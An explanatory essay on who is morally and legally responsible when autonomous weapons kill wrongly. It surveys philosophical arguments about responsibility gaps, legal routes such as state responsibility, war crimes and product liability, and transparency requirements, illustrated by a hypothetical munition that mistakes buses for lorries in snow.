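*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) argues that this comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and made them fight. Nobody doubts that Kony is responsible for the people those children killed. Likewise, an adult who lets a learner driver take the car out alone is negligent. Simpson and Müller accept that responsibility gaps can occur elsewhere, as when two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler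 in Britain in 1993 and the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. Unlike Kony, those parents had not armed the children and sent them out to kill.

This is a good reply to premise 3 when the commander knows, or should know, that the weapon lacks the necessary judgement. It is weaker when the weapon has passed every reasonable test, because the commander then has reason to trust it, whereas nobody has reason to trust a child soldier.

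Himmelreich (2019) attacks the same premise with an account of what control is. Roughly, commanders control an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if they gave the order and would not happen if they didn't. They need not choose the exact result. A killer who leaves the choice of victim to chance is still responsible if someone other than the person he hoped for dies. Himmelreich limits his claim to cases where commanders have a real choice, meaning that launching the weapon risks harm and holding it back does not.

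Whether a commander controls an outcome depends partly on which situations count as similar, a question Himmelreich sets aside. Suppose a munition mistakes buses for lorries only in heavy snow. If the similar situations are launches in heavy snow over a road with buses, the deaths follow from the order nearly every time, and the commander controls them. If they include all launches of this munition, the deaths hardly ever follow, and it seems more accurate to say that the commander controlled a small risk. Whether the commander deserves blame then depends on whether it was reasonable to take that risk and whether anyone had told the commander about the problem with snow.

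### The machine

Sparrow's case for premise 4 rests on punishment. To be morally responsible is to be a proper object of praise and blame, and so of reward and punishment. Punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer in a way that would seriously wrong them if they were innocent. Soldiers could smash a drone, but that would not punish it. If engineers built a machine that could suffer in this way, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would not spare anyone from dying.

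Some philosophers would still hold machines responsible. Daniel Tigard, whom Oimann quotes, suggests that people can sanction a machine by restricting what it may do or rewriting its code. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* by John Danaher, Christian List compares some AI systems to group agents such as companies, which can bear a form of responsibility. But unlike a company, a drone has no money to pay victims and no directors who can explain its decisions, and rewriting its code is a repair rather than a sanction. Oimann also rejects the proposal, because the software and hardware that people gave a weapon still limit its choices.

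Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that it is incoherent to credit a weapon with genuine decisions while denying that it is responsible for them. In his view, the weapon is either a real agent, which would itself be responsible, or a human institution in physical form, in which case the people behind it are responsible. Sparrow's comparison with children is a fair answer to the charge of incoherence, since a ten-year-old makes real decisions without being fully responsible for them. But Sparrow still has to show that a weapon could be like a ten-year-old in this respect, and current weapons are not.

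The public may be more willing than philosophers to blame the machine. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) presented Sparrow's story of the surrendering soldiers to people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Many were willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. An army wanting to deflect criticism could take advantage of this.

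### The army as a whole

Premise 5 leaves out organisations. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by spreading responsibility through the military chain of command. Sven Nyholm, another philosopher Oimann discusses, compares a military robot to a child gardening for a parent. Even if the child does most of the digging, the parent asked for the work and supervises it. Armies likewise give their weapons a task and can modify or withdraw them if they behave badly.

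Sometimes the organisation is at fault even though none of its members is. Suppose a test team records that the munition fails in snow and files its report correctly, but the unit that launches the munition never receives the report. The testers and the crew did their jobs. The army is at fault because it had no procedure for sending test results to units in the field.

Oimann calls cases like this the *problem of many hands* and distinguishes them from a responsibility gap, because the group is still responsible. She is more sceptical about moving responsibility up to the commander. Commanders train their soldiers, but other people determine how an autonomous weapon behaves, so a commander might take the blame merely for holding a certain rank. That is a fair objection to blaming the commander automatically, but the people who bought the weapon, tested it and wrote the rules for its use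 may still be to blame.

### Whether every wrongful death needs someone to blame

Sparrow's main reason for premise 1 is respect. He argues that an army treats enemy soldiers like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. He adds that wars would become more brutal if prosecutors could not identify anyone to charge. He accepts that accidents may leave nobody responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically do so.

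Simpson and Müller reply that society already accepts some deaths for which nobody is to blame. Engineers design a bridge to withstand loads and weather up to a limit, which Simpson and Müller call its *tolerance level*. If the bridge collapses under a lorry above the weight limit, the driver is to blame, and if it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, the builders are. But nobody is to blame if it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood and building it to withstand such a flood would have been unreasonably expensive. The same could be true of a well-made weapon that occasionally kills a civilian.

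They then ask when it is fair to impose such a risk on civilians who never agreed to it. They use the example of a population of 20 million, in which everyone starts with the same risk, to show that counting deaths is not enough to decide this.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Shift the risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
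| Cut it unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in a million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk saves 29 lives, but it benefits the rest by making a million people five times as likely to die. The unequal cut makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can resemble the unequal cut because they remove the risk to the soldiers they replace and may reduce the risk to enemy civilians. The weapons are permissible only if a civilian's risk of unjust death is lower from a force that uses them than from an all-human force, and is as low as technology allows.

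This test concerns a civilian's total risk, not the error rate per strike, so a more accurate weapon can still fail it if the army carries out many more strikes. The comparison also assumes that the army would otherwise have sent soldiers. If the army attacks a town only because the drones are cheap and put none of its own people in danger, the civilians' risk without the drones might have been close to zero.

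For weapons that have no aims of their own, this is the most convincing reply to Sparrow. Under it, public authorities must set and enforce the tolerance level, engineers must build to it, and commanders must use the weapon only in the conditions it allows for. Anyone who neglects one of these duties can be to blame.

Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. As Danaher summarises the argument, if the harm can be traced to humans, they are responsible, and if it cannot, there is no fitting person to blame and it is a mistake to demand one. Neither case leaves a gap. This argument works against a family that insists on blaming somebody after a pure accident, but less well against Sparrow, whose demand for someone to blame applies before the war, when an army chooses its weapons. An army can reasonably prefer a weapon that will usually leave someone to answer for its mistakes,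 just as it can prefer one that is easy to repair.

Other critics reply that responsibility gaps are not new. Oimann cites Patrick Taylor Smith, who argues that human soldiers also routinely cause deaths for which nobody is accountable. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from the American defence college DKI APCSS, similarly argues that fear, memory and time pressure have always made human judgement in war opaque, and that software could leave a better record of what a commander knew. Such a record can help expose a careless commander. But as Oimann says of technical solutions generally, tracing what caused a death does not settle whether anyone deserves blame for it.

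### Where the debate stands

Oimann sorts the debate by whether responsibility gaps exist, whether they are a new moral problem, and whether anyone can close them. Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "responsibility". Those who believe in the gap usually mean that no individual user is morally responsible, after the event, for what the weapon did. Critics often answer by listing the duties that engineers had beforehand. Both could be right, since an engineer who had a duty to test the weapon and did so properly may bear no blame for what it later did.

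Recent work tends to doubt that the technology itself is the problem. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI does not cause a responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), suggest that the dispute repeats an older one about how much reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, matter to responsibility. *Find the Gap* (2024), by Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant, points out that people often lack full knowledge and control but still hold one another responsible, partly because doing so helps them become more responsible. Danaher even welcomes some gaps, because he thinks delegating a tragic choice to a machine is sometimes better than making a person bear it.

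Sparrow has also changed his position. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he accepts that the ethical case for autonomous targeting is fairly strong in some restricted settings, and he bases his remaining objection more directly on respect for the enemy's humanity.

### The moral crumple zone

The opposite failure is to blame a person who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this failure after the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

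Elish's examples are civilian. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control back to the crew. They made the basic error of raising the nose during a stall, and just over four minutes later the plane crashed, killing all 228 people on board. But the plane's design made the error harder to correct. One pilot could not feel what the other was doing with the controls. The stall warning stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the readings, and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered it. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. The official French report listed several of these factors, while American headlines focused on the pilots.

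In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's original emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested Uber was probably not at fault but the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and Uber faced no criminal charges.

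Elish argues that attention to operators hides other people who had as much control or more. She does not claim that the operators are innocent, and the safety driver was looking down before the crash. In a counterexample she gives, the press blamed the software after a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The operators had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public.

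Armies could easily create the same problem. An operator who has four seconds to recognise a bus on a poor video feed has some control, and after the strike people will be tempted to say that a human was supervising and failed. A rule that requires a supervisor but sets no minimum time or information makes this more likely. Sparrow also thought an army could always name the commander as responsible, but only by risking an injustice to the commander.

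Looking only at the operator can also suggest a responsibility gap where there is none. Investigators who stop after finding that the operator could do nothing may conclude that nobody was to blame. They should also ask who decided that four seconds was enough.

### What a rule could require

A rule can create duties, such as testing a munition in snow or telling crews about known faults, and someone who neglects such a duty without an excuse is to blame. But naming a careful person in advance as the one responsible does not make them blameworthy. The more complete the duties are, the fewer harms will be no one's fault, though some will remain.

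The duty to answer for an outcome is easier to impose because it does not require fault. A rule could require the holder of a named post to explain each wrongful strike by a set deadline. Tigard argues in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021) that demanding answers also helps to locate responsibility. A commander might tell the families that the test report mentioned no problem with snow, and the testers would then have to explain why it didn't. The commander could also tell the families why the army launched the munition, which is part of what Sparrow thinks they are owed.

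People can also take responsibility for something that was not their fault. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone agree in advance to accept responsibility for whatever a machine does, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. The agreement could be that person's only connection to the harm. Government ministers sometimes do something similar when they resign over a scandal they knew nothing about.

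Oimann groups this proposal with compensation schemes and strict liability, as ways to put things right without finding anyone culpable. She objects that they do not satisfy victims who want to see a guilty person punished. Danaher says there is a *retribution gap* when people want someone punished but no one deserves to be. The objection is correct, but punishing someone who did nothing wrong would be worse than leaving that desire unsatisfied. This is true even if the person consented in advance, although their consent can make it fair to expect them to apologize or resign.

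A rule cannot require anyone to volunteer, but it can make accepting this responsibility a condition of holding a post. The post should be senior enough for its holder to reject the weapon or change how the army uses it. A lieutenant who signs the form because a superior ordered it has not volunteered, and would take the blame for decisions they had little power to change.

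## Who can be held legally responsible for an unlawful strike

Identifying the right person to blame does little for the victims' families unless a court, or another body with the power to act, will hear their case. The four main legal routes are a claim against the state, a prosecution of whoever launched the weapon, a prosecution of that person's commander, and a case against the people or company that built the weapon.

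Suppose an army launches a loitering munition over a road in heavy snow to destroy supply lorries. The munition mistakes a bus for a lorry and kills 12 passengers. Its manual warns that it can make this mistake in snow. The captain who ordered the launch had read the warning but never checked whether buses were running, although he or she could have done so in minutes with a scout drone. The strike was unlawful because the captain failed to take a feasible precaution.

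### The state

The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules on when a state is responsible for breaking international law in articles it completed in 2001. Lawyers widely regard the articles as customary law that binds every state, although they are not a treaty. A claimant has to show that the conduct is attributable to the state and that it broke one of the state's international obligations.

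The captain's decision to launch counts as the state's own act, even if the captain was disobeying orders, because armed forces are an organ of the state. A private software company's mistake counts as the state's act only if the state instructed, directed or controlled the company, or later adopted the conduct as its own. Even if it doesn't, the state may have broken its own duties, for example by buying the munition without a proper weapons review.

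The great advantage of this route is that the articles do not require proof that any individual was at fault. If a warning was lost between the test range and the front, nobody has to establish who lost it. However, *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI study (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), explains that the rule the army broke may have its own fault requirement. An attack is disproportionate only if the attacker should have expected excessive harm. The rule of distinction forbids making civilians "the object of attack", and some lawyers think this covers only deliberate attacks, so hitting a bus by mistake would not break the rule. Others reply that an attacker who doesn't care whether the target is civilian breaks the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The claim about the bus is strongest under the duty of precaution, which depends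 on what a reasonable commander would have done.

States disagree about malfunctions. The United States wrote in a 2021 paper, quoted by Bo and colleagues, that unintended harm from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland had written in 2017 that states remain responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, including those due to malfunction. The Swiss wording also covers only unlawful acts, which narrows the disagreement. Neither position settles which malfunctions make a strike unlawful, and a fault that nobody could have found is very different from one described in the weapon's manual.

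The states at the Geneva talks agreed in the UN's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) that the state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act involving autonomous weapons. This rules out blaming the machine, but it does not help determine whether a particular strike was wrongful.

A state responsible for an unlawful strike must stop the violation, promise not to repeat it if the circumstances call for that, and make full reparation. The victims' families usually cannot demand this themselves, because the claim belongs to their government, which may drop it for diplomatic reasons. Other states can also invoke the breach if the obligation was owed to the whole international community, but they seldom have much reason to. The International Court of Justice can hear the case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Families rarely succeed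 in suing the foreign state in their own courts either, because the International Court of Justice held in Germany v. Italy (2012) that states are immune from such claims over what their armed forces did in war.

Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. The two governments settled in 1996, before the court reached a judgment, and the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting legal responsibility. Ukrainians have a newer option, the Register of Damage, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023. People whose relatives died in Russian attacks can file claims there, but the register only records them and cannot make Russia pay.

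State responsibility also covers duties that apply long before a strike, such as reviewing new weapons, giving commanders access to legal advisers and training soldiers in IHL. Other states rarely complain about breaches of these duties alone. As Bo and colleagues note, failing to review a weapon does not normally injure another state, and outsiders may never learn of the failure.

### The person who launched the weapon

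Only serious violations of IHL are war crimes, and neglecting precautions is not a war crime in itself. Prosecutors have to prove both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. They would have to charge the captain with attacking civilians and use the neglected precautions as evidence of the captain's state of mind.

Two treaties define the crime of attacking civilians differently. Under Additional Protocol I, the attacker must act "wilfully" and the attack must cause death or serious injury. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), "intentionally" directing an attack against civilians is a crime even if nobody is hurt. Article 30 of the statute adds a general requirement of "intent and knowledge". Under that article, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

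The result depends on what the captain was thinking.

| The captain's state of mind | Guilty under Additional Protocol I? | Guilty under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to hit a bus | Yes | Yes |
| Was practically certain that the munition would hit a bus | Yes | Yes |
| Knew it might hit a bus and took the risk | Yes, according to the ICRC and international tribunals, though some lawyers disagree | Disputed, and probably not |
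| Did not think of the risk but should have | No | No |
| Could not have foreseen it | No | No |

The captain in this example knowingly took a risk, which common-law countries call *recklessness* if the risk was unjustifiable. Many other legal systems use a related idea, *dolus eventualis*, which means foreseeing a harmful result and accepting that it may happen. Many scholars read Article 30 as excluding both, because a result that may happen is not one that "will occur". Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the ICC confirmed this strict reading in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader.

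The dispute remains open partly because of the statute's wording. Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", and the article on war crimes uses the word "intentionally". If that word sets a separate standard, judges could interpret it to include some forms of risk-taking. Bo (2021) argues for this interpretation in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*. In Bo's view, someone who knowingly accepts that an attack may kill civilians acts criminally, and a law that recognises only intent and near-certainty does not cover this conduct.

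In *Targeting and the Concept of Intent* (2013), the American law professor Jens David Ohlin argues that if foreseeing and accepting a risk to civilians were enough to make someone guilty of attacking them, many lawful attacks would look like war crimes. Commanders who attack a military target near civilians nearly always foresee that some civilians may die, and IHL allows this if the expected harm is not excessive. His argument is a serious objection to *dolus eventualis*, but it has less force against recklessness, because prosecutors would also have to prove that the risk was unjustifiable. The risk of launching in snow against the manual's advice probably was unjustifiable.

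Bo concedes that even a broader definition would not help in most cases. Working with autonomous software changes what people notice and understand, so many of them never become aware of the risk, as recklessness requires. A captain who has watched the munition correctly hit lorries for weeks may stop thinking about buses. That captain may be negligent, but negligence is not enough for a conviction under either treaty, so automation bias can both cause the mistake and prevent a conviction for it.

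Whether a captain is convicted could therefore depend on the weapon's manual. Soldiers can usually assume that the people who tested and approved a weapon did their jobs, and captains aren't expected to understand every line of code. But if reviewers find that a munition is lawful only in clear weather and the manual includes that limit, launching it in snow is evidence that the captain knew of the danger, while a vague manual makes the captain harder to convict.

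In a different case, the link works and an operator watches the munition head for the bus without calling it off. The Asser Institute's *New publication failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes research by Bo on a nearly identical case, in which a weapon programmed to attack tanks attacks a bus full of civilians. Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act despite a duty to do so. The Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions because the states that negotiated it could not agree on one.

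Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that liability for failing to act also depends on how the crime is defined. Such liability seems possible only for crimes that require a result, such as a death. The Protocol's version requires a result, whereas the Rome Statute's version punishes the act of directing an attack, which the idle operator did not do. However, the Protocol requires prosecutors to prove that the attack caused the deaths, and Bo and colleagues expect opaque software to make this harder.

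Suspects are most likely to be tried in their own army's courts. Any party to the Geneva Conventions must also search for people suspected of grave breaches, whatever their nationality, and either try them or hand them over, but it needs them in custody first. The ICC can act when national authorities are unwilling or unable to, mainly on crimes committed on the territory of a member state or by its nationals. Because Ukraine is a member, the court could in principle hear a case about a Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia even though Russia is not a member, but it would have to wait for someone to arrest the suspect.

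National law can cover more conduct. Some countries criminalise certain war crimes committed through negligence, and an army can discipline a careless officer without a trial. A foreign court is less free to apply its ordinary criminal law, because lawful combatants are immune from prosecution for violence that complied with IHL. That immunity would not protect the captain if the launch broke the duty of precaution, but the court would first have to decide whether it did.

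### The commander

Command responsibility seems to avoid the problem of intent. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if they knew, or should have known, about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, so a careless commander can be guilty.

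A colonel who learns that crews are deliberately attacking buses and does nothing can be held responsible under Article 28, whether the crews use autonomous weapons or rifles. But the captain in the snow was at most reckless. If recklessness is not enough for a war crime, the captain did not commit one, and the colonel, however careless, cannot be guilty of failing to prevent it.

Some lawyers would avoid this by treating the munition itself as the colonel's subordinate. But Article 28 applies only if a subordinate commits a crime, which a munition cannot do because it cannot form an intention. A commander also cannot punish a munition, and punishment is half of what the article requires. States at the Geneva talks have also agreed, in their guiding principles, that nobody should anthropomorphise these weapons.

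Bo and colleagues cite the lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who suggest that commanders have effective control over an autonomous weapon if they can monitor it constantly, change its instructions and abort the attack. Commanders would then have a duty to keep up with the technology, and one who ignored an update that made the weapon more accurate could be negligent. The proposal would be of little use for a munition that keeps flying after jamming cuts its link, since nobody can monitor it or abort the attack. And a commander with that much control is really the weapon's user. Prosecutors could charge such a person directly, but they would then have to prove intent, which they had hoped to avoid.

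### The makers

Under the Rome Statute, an engineer working in an office can be liable for aiding a war crime, including by providing the means for it, but only if the engineer acts "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who hid the problem with snow to win a contract did not do so for the purpose of killing bus passengers. Prosecutors would also have to link the engineer's work to an armed conflict that may have started years later, and identify the right person among several teams of designers, programmers and image labellers. An engineer who changes the target list during a war is easier to connect to a strike, but prosecutors would still have to prove that there was a crime and that the engineer aided it. The ICC could not try the engineer's company, because it can try only people.

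Families might do better with a civil claim against the company. Under *product liability*, a maker can owe compensation for harm caused by a defective product, and many countries do not require proof of carelessness. The claimant has to show that a defect caused an injury. The defect in this case would be that the munition attacks things its buyer did not want it to attack, since being dangerous is not a defect in a weapon.

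American law shows how many obstacles such a claim can meet. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot sued the helicopter's maker. He had drowned after a crash, and the family blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions are met:

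- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The third condition is sensible because it rewards a company for reporting that its software fails in snow. The first is hard to apply to software that learns from examples. If the army specified only an error rate and the company chose the training images, it is doubtful that the army approved the part of the design that failed, so a court might reject the defence.

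Foreign victims face a further barrier. Relatives of people who died on the Iranian airliner sued the US government and the companies that built the *Vincennes*'s Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed all the claims. It reasoned that neither the armed forces nor their suppliers owe a duty of care to people targeted in combat, even by mistake. The bus passengers' families would probably lose for the same reason, no matter what the company had hidden.

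Secrecy can end a case even when the victims served in the government's own forces. In 1987 Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. Survivors and relatives sued the makers of the ship's Phalanx gun, alleging that the gun was defective. The government invoked the *state secrets privilege*, which lets it withhold evidence that would endanger national security. In *Bareford v. General Dynamics* (1992), an appeals court threw out the whole case because trying the claims would have exposed secrets. A claim about target-recognition software would raise the same difficulty, because evidence of which objects the software misidentifies would be very useful to an enemy.

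Claimants may have a better chance in Europe. A new EU directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It also lets courts presume a defect if a company fails to disclose evidence when ordered to. But no court has yet decided whether the directive covers deaths caused by an army abroad, and governments will still want to protect military secrets.

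The final report of the UN expert group in Geneva, adopted on 4 September 2026 according to EJIL: Talk!, adds little on legal responsibility. In *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026) find that the report's framework places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous capabilities. They call for continuous legal review of systems that undergo material changes, stronger technical standards, and a structured way for industry and independent experts to contribute to future rules.

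Treaties normally bind states, which then pass laws that bind companies, so it is not unusual for a treaty to place no direct duties on companies. It matters more whether governments will have to impose such duties themselves, and there is a good case for requiring them to. In *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) points out that companies make the design choices that shape military AI long before anyone deploys it. For example, a company chooses the images used to train a system, and might leave out snowy scenes, before any officer reads the manual.

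### Whether existing law is enough

Some governments think the law needs no additions, and the 2022 report by the UN Group of Governmental Experts lists this view among the options states proposed. In a statement to the talks, the United Kingdom placed accountability with the trained operators who use a system, the commanders at every level who are responsible for operations, and the specialists who advise them. The UK also said it already tests new weapons for compliance with international law at several stages of development.

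Supporters of this position argue that legal duties have always bound people and states, never weapons. An army has duties when it buys an artillery gun, and the crew has duties when it fires the gun. The same duties apply when the munition is autonomous. Most of the obstacles described above also long predate autonomous weapons. The dispute over recklessness, the immunity of states and the secrecy of weapon designs apply equally to artillery. On this view, states should enforce existing law before writing more.

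This is right about duties, and it is a good answer to the claim that no law governs autonomous weapons. But a duty is of limited use to the families if nobody can bring a case about it. The argument also overlooks that autonomous weapons are likely to change why unlawful strikes happen. When soldiers pick each target themselves, prosecutors can sometimes prove that they meant to hit civilians. If software picks the target, more of the unlawful strikes will come from people taking risks or failing to think, where criminal law is weakest. These gaps already existed, but autonomous weapons could make them matter more often.

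### Proposals to close the gaps

In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that criminal law is unsuitable when a weapon does something that looks like a war crime but nobody acted wilfully. She proposed making states liable for serious violations of IHL by their autonomous weapons, much as a court can order compensation for a *tort*, or civil wrong. In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the proposal to all weapons and to lawful attacks, so that a state would have to compensate the civilians it harmed even if it broke no rule.

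The later version would remove most of the disputes in this case, because the families would not have to prove what the captain knew, whether the precautions were adequate, or why the software failed. They would still have to show who launched the munition and what harm it did, which can be difficult if the wreckage is unmarked and several armies use the same model.

It would also put a price on carelessness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mistaken strike kills 12 people and the state owes $200,000 for each. If a launch has a 2% chance of such a mistake, the expected bill is

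0.02 × 12 × $200,000 = $48,000.

If the army loosens the limits and the chance rises to 21%, the expected cost is $504,000 per launch, compared with a few hundred dollars for a scout flight.

Putting a price on civilian deaths can also make them seem acceptable to a rich army, which may decide that destroying a lorry is worth $48,000. War torts would therefore have to exist alongside criminal law, as Crootof intends. The larger obstacle is political, because states that will not accept a binding treaty on autonomous weapons are unlikely to accept having to pay automatically for lawful attacks. The United States and others sometimes pay victims voluntarily, but they prefer to decide when and how much.

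Bo and colleagues propose less radical changes. They want states to settle who must do what at each stage, from programming to launch, and what each person must know. For the munition in the snow, this might make a named engineer responsible for reporting the test results, a named reviewer for setting weather limits, and the captain for checking the forecast. A judge could then compare what people did with what they were required to do. They also recommend that states share their procedures for weapons reviews, legal advice and investigations. States could adopt most of this without a treaty, but nothing would force reluctant states to take part.

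All of these routes require an investigation. States have a duty to investigate suspected grave breaches and to suppress other violations of IHL, but no treaty specifies how. The findings depend heavily on the kind of investigation the army opens. A criminal investigation would look for a war crime by the captain and might close if it found no intent. A safety investigation would examine why the software failed. An administrative investigation could find that half the crews in the brigade ignore the weather limits. Bo and colleagues recommend frequent, routine administrative investigations because failures with autonomous weapons are likely to involve many small lapses rather than a crime by one person.

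They also suggest that engineers list and classify a weapon's possible failures during development. If "mistakes buses for lorries in snow" is on the list, the army cannot later describe a strike on a bus in snow as an unforeseeable accident. Critics cited in the study say investigators have too often accepted such descriptions. Armies also tend to trust military sources over civilian ones and to treat each incident separately, so they miss patterns. Outsiders can seldom correct these errors because they depend on the state to share its evidence, unless the UN Security Council has given them binding powers.

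Bo and colleagues conclude from the duty to investigate that using a weapon would probably be incompatible with IHL if its design prevents a state from tracing unlawful conduct back to people. That would give lawyers a reason to reject such a weapon before it is used, without waiting for a new treaty.

Claimants and prosecutors must prove more about control and knowledge under some legal routes than others, but nearly all the routes depend on records that the army or the company holds.

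| Route | Needs proof of control? | Needs proof of knowledge? | Needs access to records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | Not over the munition in flight, but the conduct must be attributable to the state | Not one person's knowledge, though some rules depend on what attackers could foresee | Yes, to show which precautions were feasible |
| War crime by the person who launched the weapon | Yes: the person launched it or, under some laws, could have stopped it | Yes: intent or near-certainty, and under some laws awareness of a risk | Yes: orders, manuals and video |
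| Command responsibility | Yes: effective control over the people who committed the crime | Yes, but "should have known" is enough | Yes: reports that reached the commander |
| Aiding a war crime by programming the weapon | No, but the work must have contributed to the crime | Yes, and at the ICC also the purpose of helping | Yes: development records |
| Product liability | No | Often not, but a contractor's defence may depend on what it knew | Yes: designs and test results, which may be secret |
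| War torts, in the 2022 version | No, only that the state carried out the attack | No | Few: enough to show whose weapon it was and whom it harmed |

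## What transparency means and how compliance could be checked

Transparency determines whether courts, investigators and others outside an army or a manufacturer can see the records that legal claims depend on. It also matters to operators and foreign governments. An operator needs a few facts within seconds, while a foreign government may want evidence a year later, so information that helps one may be useless to the other.

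### Who needs to know what

*Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) distinguishes *internal transparency*, which is for an army's own personnel, from *external transparency*, which is for people outside it. Each has several audiences, who have different decisions to make.

| Audience | What they need to know | When | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | What the weapon can and cannot recognise, what it is tracking now, and whether the link works | In training, then throughout the attack | Whether to let the attack continue |
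| Commander | Error rates in conditions like today's, known faults, and recent software changes | Before each launch order | Whether to launch, and with what limits |
| Legal reviewer | Test results, including failures, and the conditions of the tests | Before the army adopts the weapon, and after significant changes | Whether to approve, restrict or reject it |
| Investigator | Launch order, video, commands, software version and earlier fault reports | Soon after a strike, from records made during it | Who has to answer for the strike, and what to repair |
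| Other states | Policies, review procedures, and evidence of human control in disputed attacks | Regularly, and after a suspicious attack | Whether to trust an agreement or challenge a breach |
| Public and victims' families | Policies, civilian deaths, and the findings of inquiries | Regularly, and after each wrongful strike | Whether to support the policy or claim compensation |

Operators mainly need a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, which the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine call *display transparency*. A screen that labels a vehicle "lorry" is of limited use if it doesn't show the software's confidence level, or that the picture is two seconds old.

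Legal reviewers need to know how many tests a weapon went through as well as its score. A munition with a true error rate of 10% would still have a 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% chance of attacking the right vehicle in 20 trials out of 20. To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, testers need about 300 trials without a mistake, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Marijan gives the example of a reconnaissance system that works well in Ukraine and is then used in a desert. Some experts she cites want armies to certify a system again before using it in a new environment, and a commander would need to know whether anyone had done so.

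*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists what people must establish after a weapon's use: why the system behaved as it did, why it had the effects it had, and whether those responsible reasonably anticipated the effects and tried to avoid undue harm. A video of the strike helps investigators explain the effects, but to find out what a captain could have anticipated, they also need the manual and any fault reports that reached the unit.

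Governments are most willing to promise internal transparency. The US-led Political Declaration on military AI, which 54 states had endorsed by January 2025, calls for the development of military AI to be transparent to and auditable by "relevant defense personnel". A state could fully comply without disclosing anything to victims' families or other governments.

### Five terms for five qualities

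Documents on autonomous weapons often list predictability, reliability, understandability, explainability and traceability together, as if they were one quality. *Box IV*, a statement by Stop Killer Robots to the Geneva talks in March 2026, asked delegates to restore four of these words to the UN draft. The five qualities are easier to tell apart when applied to one weapon, such as the munition that mistakes buses for lorries in heavy snow.

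| Term | What it asks | The munition in the snow |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Can people tell beforehand what the system will do? | Yes, if crews know that it attacks buses in snow |
| Reliability | How consistently does it do what it should, under stated conditions? | Very consistently in clear weather, poorly in snow |
| Understandability | Can a particular person grasp how it behaves and why? | An engineer may, while a new operator may not |
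| Explainability | Can someone give an accurate and intelligible account of why it produced an output? | Only if engineers can find out what made the bus look like a lorry |
| Traceability | Do records exist from which people can reconstruct what happened? | Yes, if the army kept the order, the video and the software version |

Holland Michel's study for UNIDIR, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), focuses on predictability and understandability. He prefers "understandability" to "explainability" because the term also accounts for what the person can understand and does not suggest that the machine does the explaining.

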